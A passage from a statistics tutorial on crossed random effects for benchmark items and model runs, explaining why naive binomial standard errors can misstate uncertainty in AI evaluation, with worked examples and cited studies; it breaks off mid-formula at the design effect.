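# Crossed random effects for benchmark items and model runs: when naive standard errors understate uncertainty in AI evaluation

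## Pass/fail records and the binomial standard error

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Many benchmarks score each answer as a pass or a fail, and the headline result is the share of passes. That share is uncertain because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and because the questions are usually a selection from the many that the benchmark's makers could have asked. Researchers express this uncertainty as a standard error or a confidence interval, usually calculated as if each pass or fail were a separate coin toss.

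Benchmark results seldom have that form. The same question comes up in several attempts, and each attempt covers many questions, so the outcomes are grouped both by question and by attempt. Crossed random effects are the statistical tool for such data. Psychologists who study language took up the idea in the 1970s, for experiments in which many people respond to the same words.

### Items, runs and the pass rate

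An item is one benchmark question or task, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A run is one attempt by a model at all the items. Runs may differ by sampling seed (the randomness in generating an answer from an unchanged model) or by training seed (the randomness in training or fine-tuning a copy of a model). The invented record below has five items and four runs that differ only by sampling seed.

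| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Item's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Run's pass rate | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The pass rate is the share of outcomes that are passes, here 12 of 20, or 0.60. Repeating the whole exercise would probably give a slightly different rate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the pass rate across such repetitions, or the typical distance between one repetition's result and the long-run average. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. The usual method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. The normal approximation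 is rough with only 20 outcomes, but it is good enough for an illustration.

### The binomial formula

Suppose an outcome Y equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its average is p. Its squared distance from that average is (1−p)² when the model passes and p² when it fails, so its variance is

p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p).

The pass rate is the average of N such outcomes. Its variance depends on the variance of each outcome and on the covariance between each pair, which is positive when the two outcomes tend to be the same.

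Var(pass rate) = (1/N²) × [sum of the N variances + sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs]

If the outcomes are independent, every covariance is zero. What remains is N·p(1−p)/N², and its square root is the binomial standard error:

SE = √(p(1−p)/N).

For the grid, the binomial standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20) = 0.110, which gives a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.81. Statisticians often call this standard error naive when they apply it to grouped data.

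Whether the binomial standard error is right depends on the covariances between outcomes. *Linear models and linear mixed effects models in R with linguistic applications* (Winter, 2013), a tutorial for linguists, ranks independence as by far the most important assumption of any statistical test. Its rule of thumb is that each subject should contribute one data point. In the grid, each item contributes four, and they are clearly correlated. After item A has passed three times, a fourth pass is likely. If all 20 outcomes were independent with a 60% chance of passing, an item would have the same result in all four runs with probability 0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴, or about 16%, but three of the five items do.

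Real records look much like the invented one. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, and the lowest figure for any model was 64.6%. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its attempts under the more detailed of the study's two prompts. If outcomes were independent, a model with that pass rate would get five matching results on only about 9% of problems.

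The 20 outcomes of the small grid form 190 pairs. Thirty of these pairs share an item and 40 share a run, and the binomial formula sets the covariance to zero for all of them. If the items represent a wider set of questions, the pairs that share an item have a positive covariance, and omitting it makes the standard error too small.

### The same number from a logistic regression

Some analysts fit a regression instead of using the formula by hand. For pass/fail data the standard choice is logistic regression, which works with the logit, or log-odds, of a pass:

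logit(p) = log(p/(1−p)).

A pass rate of 0.50 has a logit of 0, and 0.60 has a logit of 0.405. A logit can be any real number, and it always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The simplest logistic regression has only an intercept, β, the common logit of every outcome. With K passes among N outcomes, the log of the probability of the data is

ℓ(β) = Kβ − N·log(1 + e^β).

Its slope is K − Np, which is zero when p = K/N, so the fitted probability is just the observed pass rate. Its curvature is −Np(1−p). The sharper the curve at its peak, the more precisely the data locate β, and the standard theory of maximum likelihood takes the standard error to be one over the square root of the curvature's size:

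SE(β) = 1/√(Np(1−p)).

That is an error in log-odds. To turn it into an error in the pass rate, multiply by the rate at which p changes with β, which is p(1−p):

p(1−p) × 1/√(Np(1−p)) = √(p(1−p)/N).

In the grid, β is 0.405 with a standard error of 0.456 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a pass rate of 0.6. Multiplying that standard error by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 converts it to the pass-rate scale and gives about 0.110, the same as the binomial standard error.

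The regression agrees with the hand formula because both assume that the N outcomes are independent. The expression for ℓ(β) comes from multiplying the probabilities of the outcomes together, which is valid only under that assumption. The regression does offer a better interval. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the logit scale and then converting the ends gives 0.38 to 0.79, and an interval built this way can never go below 0 or above 1. But it still assumes independence, so switching from the hand formula to regression software does not account for dependence between outcomes.

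### Random effects, crossed and nested

The repair begins with a description of what the outcomes share. A random effect is a shift common to all outcomes from one item, or from one run, that the analyst treats as a draw from a distribution. Item C has a pass rate of 0.75, which is 0.15 above the overall rate. Run 3 has a pass rate of 0.40, which is 0.20 below it. The failure of item C in run 3 then splits into

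0 = 0.60 + 0.15 − 0.20 − 0.55,

where the last term is the residual, the part that neither the item nor the run accounts for. These are raw deviations, and with so few outcomes behind each of them a good part is luck.

A fixed effect, by contrast, is a quantity the analyst wants to know for its own sake, such as the overall pass rate. In *Scalable logistic regression with crossed random effects*, Ghosh, Hastie and Owen (2021) give the usual criterion that random effects are natural when the levels in the data are a subset of a much larger set of possible levels. Item C meets this criterion because the analyst is interested in it only as one of many questions of its kind.

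Analysts usually care more about the spread of the shifts than about any single shift. A variance component is the variance of one set of shifts. A grid of items and runs has an item variance σ²_A, a run variance σ²_B and a residual variance σ²_E. In one of Winter's examples, six speakers respond to seven social scenarios, once politely and once informally, and the outcome is voice pitch in hertz. The fitted variances are 4,015 for speakers, 219 for scenarios and 646 for the residual. Most of the variation in pitch is therefore between speakers, partly because the model has no term for their sex. In a benchmark like the one Zhou and colleagues used, where most problems either pass in every run or fail in every run, the item variance is the largest.

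Whether runs have a variance of their own depends on whether they are crossed with the items or nested in them. Runs are crossed with items when the same run effect applies to every item. For example, four copies of a model might be fine-tuned with different training seeds. A copy that comes out of training slightly weak will tend to do worse on all the items, which lowers its whole column of the grid. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a statistical model of this type for experiments on language models, with session (an independently started conversation) and item as the crossed factors.

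Runs are nested in items when a run label has no meaning outside its own item. Zhou and colleagues sent the five attempts at each problem as separate requests in one batch job, so the third attempt at one problem and the third attempt at another shared only a number. Their design is "fully crossed" in the sense that every problem has all five attempts, but a full table does not by itself create a shared run effect. If shuffling the outcomes within each item would lose no information, the runs are nested, and run-to-run variation belongs in the residual. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-education tasks with three runs of each, treats runs as nested. Its standard error has a between-task part and a within-task part, but none for a run as a whole.

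One difficulty remains with pass/fail data. Shifts that add up on the scale of the pass rate can leave the range of possible probabilities. Item A is 0.40 above the overall rate and run 2 is 0.20 above it, so their sum puts the chance of a pass at 1.20. The logit scale has no such ceiling. With the explanatory variables left out, the model of Ghosh and colleagues is

logit P(item i passes in run j) = μ + a_i + b_j,

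where μ is the intercept, the item effects a_i come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²_A, and the run effects b_j come from one with mean 0 and variance σ²_B. This is a logistic mixed model, "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. Take away a_i and b_j and it is the naive regression of the previous paragraphs. The variances are now in units of log-odds, and the same shift has different consequences at different levels: an effect of +1 moves a pass rate of 0.60 to 0.80, but one of 0.95 only to 0.98.

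### The same problem in psycholinguistics

The problem of shared items is older than computer benchmarks. Psychologists who study language typically show a group of participants the same list of words and measure, for example, how fast the participants respond. For a long time, these psychologists treated the participants as a sample from a population but treated the words as if no others existed. E. B. Coleman raised the issue in 1964, and the psychologist Herbert Clark made it famous in 1973 with *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

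Suppose an experimenter finds that people recognize 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing more people gives a more precise estimate for those 40 words, but it cannot show that people recognize nouns in general faster, since the 20 nouns may happen to be easy. In *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, a later summary of his research, Clark describes the claims that result from ignoring this possibility as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". His remedy was a single conservative test that combined an analysis averaging over words with one averaging over participants. Simulations soon showed that either analysis alone could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, according to Forster and Dickinson in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

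Software later made it practical to fit both sets of effects at once. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) introduced psycholinguists to the method and to a free program for it, which Bates had written. The paper begins with a constructed example of three participants and three words. The first participant's response to the first word under one condition takes 466 milliseconds. Up to rounding, this is the sum of an average of 522.2, a shift of −26.2 for a fast participant, a shift of −28.3 for an easy word and a residual of −2.0. The grid of items and runs above has the same structure, with runs in place of participants.

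They also simulated experiments with 20 participants and 40 items in which the treatment had no effect. At a nominal 5% level, a test that averaged over the items gave a significant result 23.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the mixed model with crossed effects.

Some researchers had proposed nesting items within participants because a word familiar to one person may be strange to another. Baayen and colleagues objected that nesting assumes a word's effects on different participants need have nothing in common, and reported that in their experience an item effect is almost always needed. The objection applies even more strongly to benchmarks, because a hard mathematics problem stays hard however often the model tries it. A companion article in the same journal, *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008), made a similar case for crossed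 effects and extended it to yes-or-no outcomes, which benchmarks often record.

A benchmark of realistic size might have 200 items and 10 runs, which makes 2,000 outcomes. At a pass rate of 0.60, the binomial standard error is 1.1 percentage points, and 30 more runs of the same items would halve it. This formula treats the outcomes as independent trials, but of the roughly two million pairs of outcomes, 9,000 share an item and 199,000 share a run. Zhou and colleagues found that the interval from this kind of pooling was about half as wide as it should be for one purpose and twice as wide as it should be for another.

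## Decide what the items and runs represent

The interval that Zhou and colleagues examined was too wide for their 99 programming problems but too narrow for programming problems of that kind in general. A standard error describes how much results would vary over repetitions, so its value depends on what the analyst decides a repetition would keep and what it would replace. A repeat of the benchmark could use the same questions or new ones, and the same copy of the model on the same servers or a newly trained copy somewhere else.

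### The same questions or new ones

If the target is the fixed benchmark, the pass rate estimates the average chance of a pass over the listed items only. In the small grid of five items, item E failed in all four runs. It would probably fail again in a repeat, so its difficulty adds nothing to the spread across repeats. If the target is the item population, a repeat would draw five new items, perhaps none as hard as E, and the pass rate would change for that reason alone. The estimate is 0.60 for both targets, but the standard error differs.

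Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that researchers should treat a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen "super-population", because this lets them study the skill behind the score. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single answer then has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the choice of question and 1/6 from randomness in the answer. If a benchmark has 100 such questions and the model answers each ten times, averaging the answers reduces the second part to 1/60 per question. The standard error is √((1/12 + 1/60)/100), or 3.2 percentage points, for the population, and √((1/60)/100), or 1.3 points, for the 100 questions themselves. The binomial formula applied to all 1,000 answers gives 1.6 points, which is too small for the population and too large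 for the 100 questions.

A model that always gives the same answers to the same questions can still score differently on new ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A always gets the same 50 right and model B the same 52. Repeating the test would reproduce these scores exactly, but with another 100 questions of equal quality, A's score would typically move by about 5 points. B's two extra correct answers are therefore weak evidence that it is the better model. Wang holds that most people who run benchmarks care about the models' ability and not the particular questions. The exceptions are cases where the questions themselves matter, such as a driving test with a published question list or a famous open problem.

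*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the fixed benchmark as the target when reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed collection such as an item bank. Repeating any of these evaluations would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. The paper recommends targeting the population of problems only for broader questions, such as whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems that a model can solve.

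The two papers disagree about comparisons between models, but their positions are compatible. In Wang's example, B certainly does better than A on those 100 questions, but we don't know whether it is better at questions of that kind in general. Someone choosing a model for new work needs to know that, so the fixed-benchmark interval would give them false confidence.

### What sampling theory adds

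Economists face a similar decision when their data come in groups, such as workers in the same state. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2023) argues that the decision to adjust should depend on how researchers sampled the groups and how they assigned the treatment. The article rejects the usual advice, which was to adjust whenever outcomes within a group are correlated. A 2017 version advises against any adjustment if neither the sampling nor the assignment was done by group, even when adjusting would change the standard error a great deal.

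Repeated answers to one benchmark item form a group, and how much of the variance between items belongs in the standard error depends on the share of the target's items that the benchmark contains. If the target is the benchmark itself, the share is 100% and the item variance stays out of the standard error. If the target is a large population of items, the share is close to zero and the item variance is included. If the target is a bank of 500 items and the benchmark has 400 of them drawn at random, ordinary sampling theory keeps only a fifth of the item variance.

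The difference can be large. Abadie and colleagues estimated the relation between college attendance and earnings for 2.6 million people in the 2000 US census. The standard error was 0.0012 without an adjustment for states and 0.0269 with the conventional adjustment, which assumes that the sampled states are a tiny fraction of all states. But the sample covered every state, and a formula that accounted for this gave 0.0035.

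They also point out that one cannot tell from the data whether the sampling was clustered. For benchmarks, this means that a large item variance is not enough to choose the target. A logistic mixed model will estimate a large item variance on almost any benchmark, because questions differ in difficulty. Whether that variance belongs in the standard error depends on the claim the analyst wants to make.

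### Benchmarks are not random samples

Miller's supposition about the item population does not account for the fact that people choose benchmark items for a purpose. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out in a computer terminal, dropped saturated tasks, which models had come to solve almost every time. A pass rate on the remaining tasks is weak evidence about terminal work in general, which includes plenty of easy tasks. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) makes the broader objection that benchmark tasks are only similar to the tasks people care about, and argues that a benchmark score is rarely a good guide to performance on real work.

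Even with these objections, the fixed benchmark is not the better target for someone interested in more than the listed items. The population standard error is still useful because it estimates how far the score would move if the same makers had collected another set of items by the same methods. It leaves out the gap between those items and real work, so it understates the uncertainty about real work.

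The items in a fixed benchmark may still change. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing those tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. A pass rate for a fixed benchmark should therefore come with a version number.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

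*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al.), guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, covers both targets. It calls performance on a fixed benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". It analyzes the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge).

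NIST's *New Report*, which announces this work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they include differences in question difficulty that would be the same in every repeat. More trials per question make the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise. Logistic mixed models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but they need additional assumptions about the data. NIST says the models provide some ways to check those assumptions.

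Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show how much the target matters. The models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about simple tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). On the penguin task, a model's results on any one question varied less across trials, but the questions differed more in difficulty. With equal numbers of questions and repeated trials, the penguin task should therefore have the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy but the wider one for generalized accuracy.

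Some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose between the two measures and asks only that they state their choice explicitly. Generalized accuracy is the better default for claims about what a model can do. Benchmark accuracy suits narrower purposes, such as checking whether a software update has changed a model's results on a standard set of items.

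### What a run label refers to

In most repeated tests, the runs are separate calls to one unchanged model, so they are nested, like the attempts in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Using the same seed for a whole run should make no practical difference, because each item has a different prompt and there is no reason why a seed that helps with one prompt should help with the next.

Other repeated designs have the same structure. *Brittlebench* (2026) studies how small changes to a prompt affect results, with the changes nested within items. Its statistical model has one term for an item's difficulty and another for the changes made to that item.

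Runs are crossed with items when they differ in something that reaches every item. The table lists common cases.

| What differs between runs | Do the items in a run share it? | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed, with a separate call for each answer | No | Nested |
| Training seed | Yes | Crossed |
| Server configuration or the software that runs the model | Yes | Crossed |
| Version of the test harness (the program that poses and scores the items) | Yes | Crossed |
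| Time of day, if each run has its own time slot | Perhaps | Crossed if time affects the results |

The question of scope applies to runs as well as items. A company releases one trained copy of a model, so a customer who wants to know how good that copy is doesn't need the variance between training seeds. But a researcher who claims that a new training method works is making a claim about all the copies the method might produce. Abadie and colleagues' argument about assignment applies here because the researcher assigns a training method to a whole copy of the model, never to single items, so all the outcomes from one copy receive the same treatment. Testing one copy on a thousand items therefore doesn't replace testing a second copy.

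### A check for run effects

The choice of target is a decision, but the analyst can test whether runs differ by more than chance. Suppose item i has probability p_i of a pass, and the outcomes within a run are independent of one another. The score of a run is the average of n such outcomes. With the items held fixed, its variance is

Var(run score) = σ²_B + (1/n) × [average of p_i(1−p_i)],

where σ²_B is the run variance on the scale of the pass rate. Without a run effect, σ²_B is zero and only the last term remains. For 500 items with an average within-item variance of 0.10, that term predicts a standard deviation of √(0.10/500), or 1.4 percentage points. If the scores of the runs spread much more widely than this, the items in a run share something.

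The observed pass rates of the items can replace the unknown p_i, with a small correction. With R runs, the average of p_i(1 − p_i) calculated from the observed rates is too small by a factor of (R−1)/R. In the small grid, items C and D each contribute 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the other three items contribute 0. The average is 0.075, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.10. The predicted variance of a run score is therefore 0.10/5 = 0.020. The four run scores of 0.60, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.60 have a variance of 0.027.

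Cochran's Q, the ratio of the two variances multiplied by R−1, is used to judge the excess. Without a run effect, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with R−1 degrees of freedom. In the grid, Q is 4.0, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about a quarter of the time. The grid therefore gives no good reason to believe that run 2's apparent strength or run 3's apparent weakness is real.

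The check is not very sensitive with few runs. With ten runs and no run effect, the observed standard deviation falls between 0.55 and 1.45 times its predicted value in 95% of cases. For the example with 500 items, this range is 0.8 to 2.1 points, so the check could easily miss a run effect with a standard deviation of 1 point. More items help because they reduce the chance variation without changing the run effect.

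Many papers publish run scores without item results, but a rougher check is still possible. The average of p_i(1−p_i) can never exceed p(1−p), where p is the overall pass rate, so the binomial standard error of a single run is an upper limit on the standard deviation of run scores that independent answers can produce. A standard deviation well above this limit requires a run effect, while one below it doesn't show whether there is one.

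*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small benchmarks. One of these, the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, has 30 questions, so if the answers within a run were independent, the standard deviation across runs would be at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. If 15 points is a true standard deviation, the answers within a run must share a cause. The figure may instead be the gap between the best and worst runs, since the paper also reports that changing the seed usually changes the number of correct answers by one or two, which is 3 to 7 points.

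Shares of variance similarly need care, because even a small share can matter. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes 0.6% of the variance in its results to repeated runs when it compares models, and 1.2% when it compares reasoning strategies. If pass/fail outcomes have a variance of 0.25, then 0.6% of it is 0.0015, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.9 points in a run's score. Part of any such share is due to chance, because noisy outcomes will vary a little between groups however they are grouped. The check removes this part by using the predicted variance, but the percentage alone still includes it.

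The result of the check also affects how to measure noise between runs. Wang warns that the standard deviation of a few run scores can be quite inaccurate, and recommends using the results for each question instead. With three runs, the typical error is about half the standard deviation's value. The item results give a much steadier figure, but only if the runs are nested, because a calculation within items misses any cause the runs share.

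### Ten runs on SWE-bench Verified

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report an unusually large set of repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, which asks an AI agent to fix 500 reported software problems and scores each fix with automated tests. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs through which a model reads files and issues commands) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between an agent's highest and lowest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. The standard deviation of an agent's scores across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

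All 12 standard deviations are below the binomial ceiling, which is between 1.7 and 2.2 points depending on the pass rate, so they don't establish that whole runs go well or badly. A smaller run effect could still exist, and a more sensitive test for it needs the within-item variance.

For two agents, Bjarnason and colleagues give enough information to estimate it. They report pass@5, the share of problems that an agent would solve at least once in five attempts, and pass^5, the share that it would solve all five times. The difference between them is the share with mixed results. For a problem with pass probability p, the chance of a mixed result in five attempts is

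1 − p⁵ − (1−p)⁵ = 5u(1−u), where u = p(1−p).

Since u is at most 1/4, the factor 1−u is between 3/4 and 1. The average of u, which is the within-item variance, therefore lies between the mixed share divided by 5 and the mixed share divided by 3.75.

| Agent | Mixed results | Within-item variance | Predicted SD of a run | Observed SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 52.9% − 15.5% = 37.4% | 0.075 to 0.100 | 1.2 to 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
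| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 76.2% − 49.1% = 27.1% | 0.054 to 0.072 | 1.0 to 1.2 points | 1.1 points |

Independent attempts at each problem account for nearly all of the observed spread, so a run effect is unnecessary for either agent. The gaps between the best and worst runs are also consistent with this. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, or 4.3 points if the standard deviation is 1.4.

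The most problematic case is Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at temperature 0, whose standard deviation of 1.8 points is close to its ceiling of 1.9. If the true standard deviation were 1.3, ten runs would give 1.8 or more about one time in 20, so one such result among 12 agents is unsurprising.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that an improvement of 2 or 3 points in a single run may be noise, and this is true even if there is no run effect. They traced the noise to small early differences. In one problem, two attempts by the same model at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens (pieces of text), then diverged in wording, and only one succeeded. Such divergences happen separately on each problem, so they largely cancel over 500 problems and would cancel further over 5,000.

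The standard deviation between runs still leaves out uncertainty from the choice of problems. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.5 points if the 500 problems are the whole target, and about 1.7 points if they represent a wider population. The binomial formula for all 5,000 attempts gives 0.7 points. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs of one model, but warns against reading them as confidence intervals on the scores because the items stayed the same.

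### Training seeds

Training seeds can produce a real run effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, which set some initial values and the order of the training data. They tested each copy with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. The copies scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

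The two researchers put the ordinary sampling error for a benchmark of that size at ±3.4 points, or a standard error of about 1.7. With one answer per item, this is also the largest standard error that independent outcomes could produce. Under a normal approximation, three scores would differ this much by chance less than once in 500 times, so the run effect is hard to doubt here. Before this experiment, they had spent several weeks trying to explain differences between training datasets that all turned out to be smaller than the gap between seeds.

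The weak copy also shows how a single tendency can affect many items in a run. It failed to produce the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its score on logic questions was about 20 points lower. In a similar case, a change of seed made a model answer "unknown" to many logic questions whose correct answer was "true". Such a tendency does not affect all items equally, so a statistical model with one shift per run is a simplification.

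*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, reports a similar standard deviation of about 5 points between training seeds. It warns against substituting other kinds of noise, such as the change in score from one checkpoint to the next within a single training run. Those checkpoints share a seed, so their spread cannot show how much the result would change with another seed.

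In other papers the effect is small. *PRISM* (2026), which trains a model to design teams of AI agents, repeated the last stage of training with three seeds for each method. Most standard deviations were below 0.6 points, and the largest was 1.94. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three training runs of the main method differed by about 0.3 points. When the same paper varied only the sampling seed, the standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.2 points on a 30-question exam. Each of those scores averaged 32 answers per question, so sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 1.5 points, and there is no sign of a run effect across sampling seeds.

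Three seeds are too few to rule out an occasional failure like the one in the Greek experiment. If one training run in ten collapsed, there would be a 73% chance that none of the three runs did. The small figures are good evidence that ordinary training runs were similar, but much weaker evidence that no run would go badly wrong.

A training seed can also change individual answers without changing the total much. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compared eight copies of a small language model, PolyPythia-410M, item by item. The copies disagreed more than binomial noise would predict on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, and less on MMLU and two other benchmarks. The paper attributes the excess to wrong options to which the model assigns almost as much probability as the right one, so that a slight change switches the answer. If a seed makes some answers right and others wrong,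 the changes largely cancel in the overall score. A check on the run scores may therefore miss changes that an item-level comparison will detect.

### Servers and test software

The same trained model can also score differently depending on the software that runs it (the inference backend). In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five backends and a reference version with the same model weights, prompts and type of processor. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved 78.5% of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, on the reference version and 61.9% on the Ollama backend. Independent changes from item to item could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, so a gap of 16.6 points needs a common cause. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to default settings and partly to small numerical differences in the calculations.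 In safety tests, the same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 points between backends.

Pape and colleagues ran every combination with 12 seeds, and in most cases the score did not change. The standard deviation between runs on one backend can therefore be zero even when scores differ greatly between backends, because all those runs share that backend's shift.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Another model in that study, Qwen3 4B, varied by only 0.4 points on GSM8K. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared five software setups on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, changing the setup changed a Llama model's results by up to 5.5 points on average over 14 measures, but a Gemma model's by no more than 1 point. When each setup used its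 default settings, they attributed about 39% of the variability a user sees to the backend and the rest to sampling noise and differing defaults.

Commercial services add another source of variation. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offer the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, and found a gap of 9.5 points between the highest and lowest scores on the AIME 2025 exam. The range of 19 values is about 3.7 standard deviations on average, so this gap suggests a standard deviation of 2.6 points, less than one question is worth on a 30-question exam. Luck could explain most of the gap unless each service answered the exam many times.

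An agent's score can also depend on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources. The pass rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest. Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and the pass rate changed by no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, agents could solve tasks by methods that need more memory, so the limit changed what the benchmark measured. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

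A resource limit or a backend is usually a setting that the evaluator chose rather than a random draw from a large set. It makes sense to name the setting and limit the claim to it, or to test several and report each. A random run effect is more appropriate for conditions that vary without anyone choosing them. Anthropic has noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. If an evaluator sends one complete run in the morning and another at night, this fluctuation would shift whole columns of the grid. If each item's attempts are instead spread at random over the day, it becomes part of the within-item variance.

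## Compute the standard error from a complete grid

A grid is complete when every run covers every item. The pass rate is then a plain average of all the outcomes. Its standard error depends on the number of items, the number of runs, and the item, run and residual variances. An analyst can calculate all three variances from the table of results using only sums and averages. These variances are enough whether the analyst treats the benchmark as fixed or as a sample from a population of items.

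### The variance of the pass rate

With I items and J runs, let Y_ij be the outcome of item i in run j. The additive model is

Y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij,

where μ is the long-run pass rate, a_i is the item's shift, b_j is the run's shift and e_ij is the residual. Their variances are σ²_A, σ²_B and σ²_E, on the scale of the pass rate and not in log-odds. All the shifts and residuals average zero, and none of them is correlated with another.

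The pass rate averages IJ outcomes. Each item's shift occurs in J of them, so its weight in the average is J/(IJ), or 1/I. Each run's shift occurs in I of them and has a weight of 1/J, while each residual occurs once. When uncorrelated quantities add up, each contributes its variance times its squared weight. The I item shifts therefore contribute I × σ²_A/I², which is σ²_A/I, and the same step for the runs and residuals gives

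Var(pass rate) = σ²_A/I + σ²_B/J + σ²_E/(IJ).

More runs shrink the run and residual terms but do nothing to the item term. More items do nothing to the run term.

The variance formula holds for pass/fail data, even though adding shifts can give a probability below 0 or above 1. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, shows that any table of pass probabilities splits exactly into an overall mean, an effect for each row, an effect for each column and an interaction, which is whatever remains in each cell. The chapter's table has a row for each model, but the algebra is the same with a row for each run. The formula requires only that the rows and columns be independent samples, so the shifts don't have to be normally distributed.

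The residual e_ij contains both the interaction between run and item and the chance variation in the single answer. With one answer per cell, the analyst can't separate them, because a run's specific weakness on one item looks the same as an unlucky failure. This rarely matters for the standard error, since the variances of both parts are divided by IJ. It would matter if the analyst treated the items and the trained copies of the model as fixed, because the interaction would then be the same in every repeat and only the chance part would vary.

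Software for mixed models usually estimates μ by maximum likelihood instead of taking a plain average. Jiang, Wand and Ghosh (2026), in *Precise asymptotics for linear mixed models with crossed random effects*, prove that in large data sets the variance of that estimate approaches σ²_A/I + σ²_B/J. The residual term disappears because they let the number of outcomes in each cell grow as well. Their proof allows some cells to have more outcomes than others, but it assumes that outcomes are normally distributed, which isn't true of passes and fails. They add that if one factor has far fewer levels than the other, its term eventually dominates. Benchmarks usually have far fewer runs than items, but the item variance is often so much larger that the item term is still larger.

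### The design effect

The naive formula uses only the variance of a single outcome, σ² = σ²_A + σ²_B + σ²_E. If the item and the run are both random draws, a single outcome is a pass with probability μ, so σ² equals μ(1−μ) and the naive variance is σ²/(IJ). The design effect is the correct variance divided by this one. With ρ_A = σ²_A/σ² for the items' share of the total variance and ρ_B = σ²_B/σ² for the runs' share, it is

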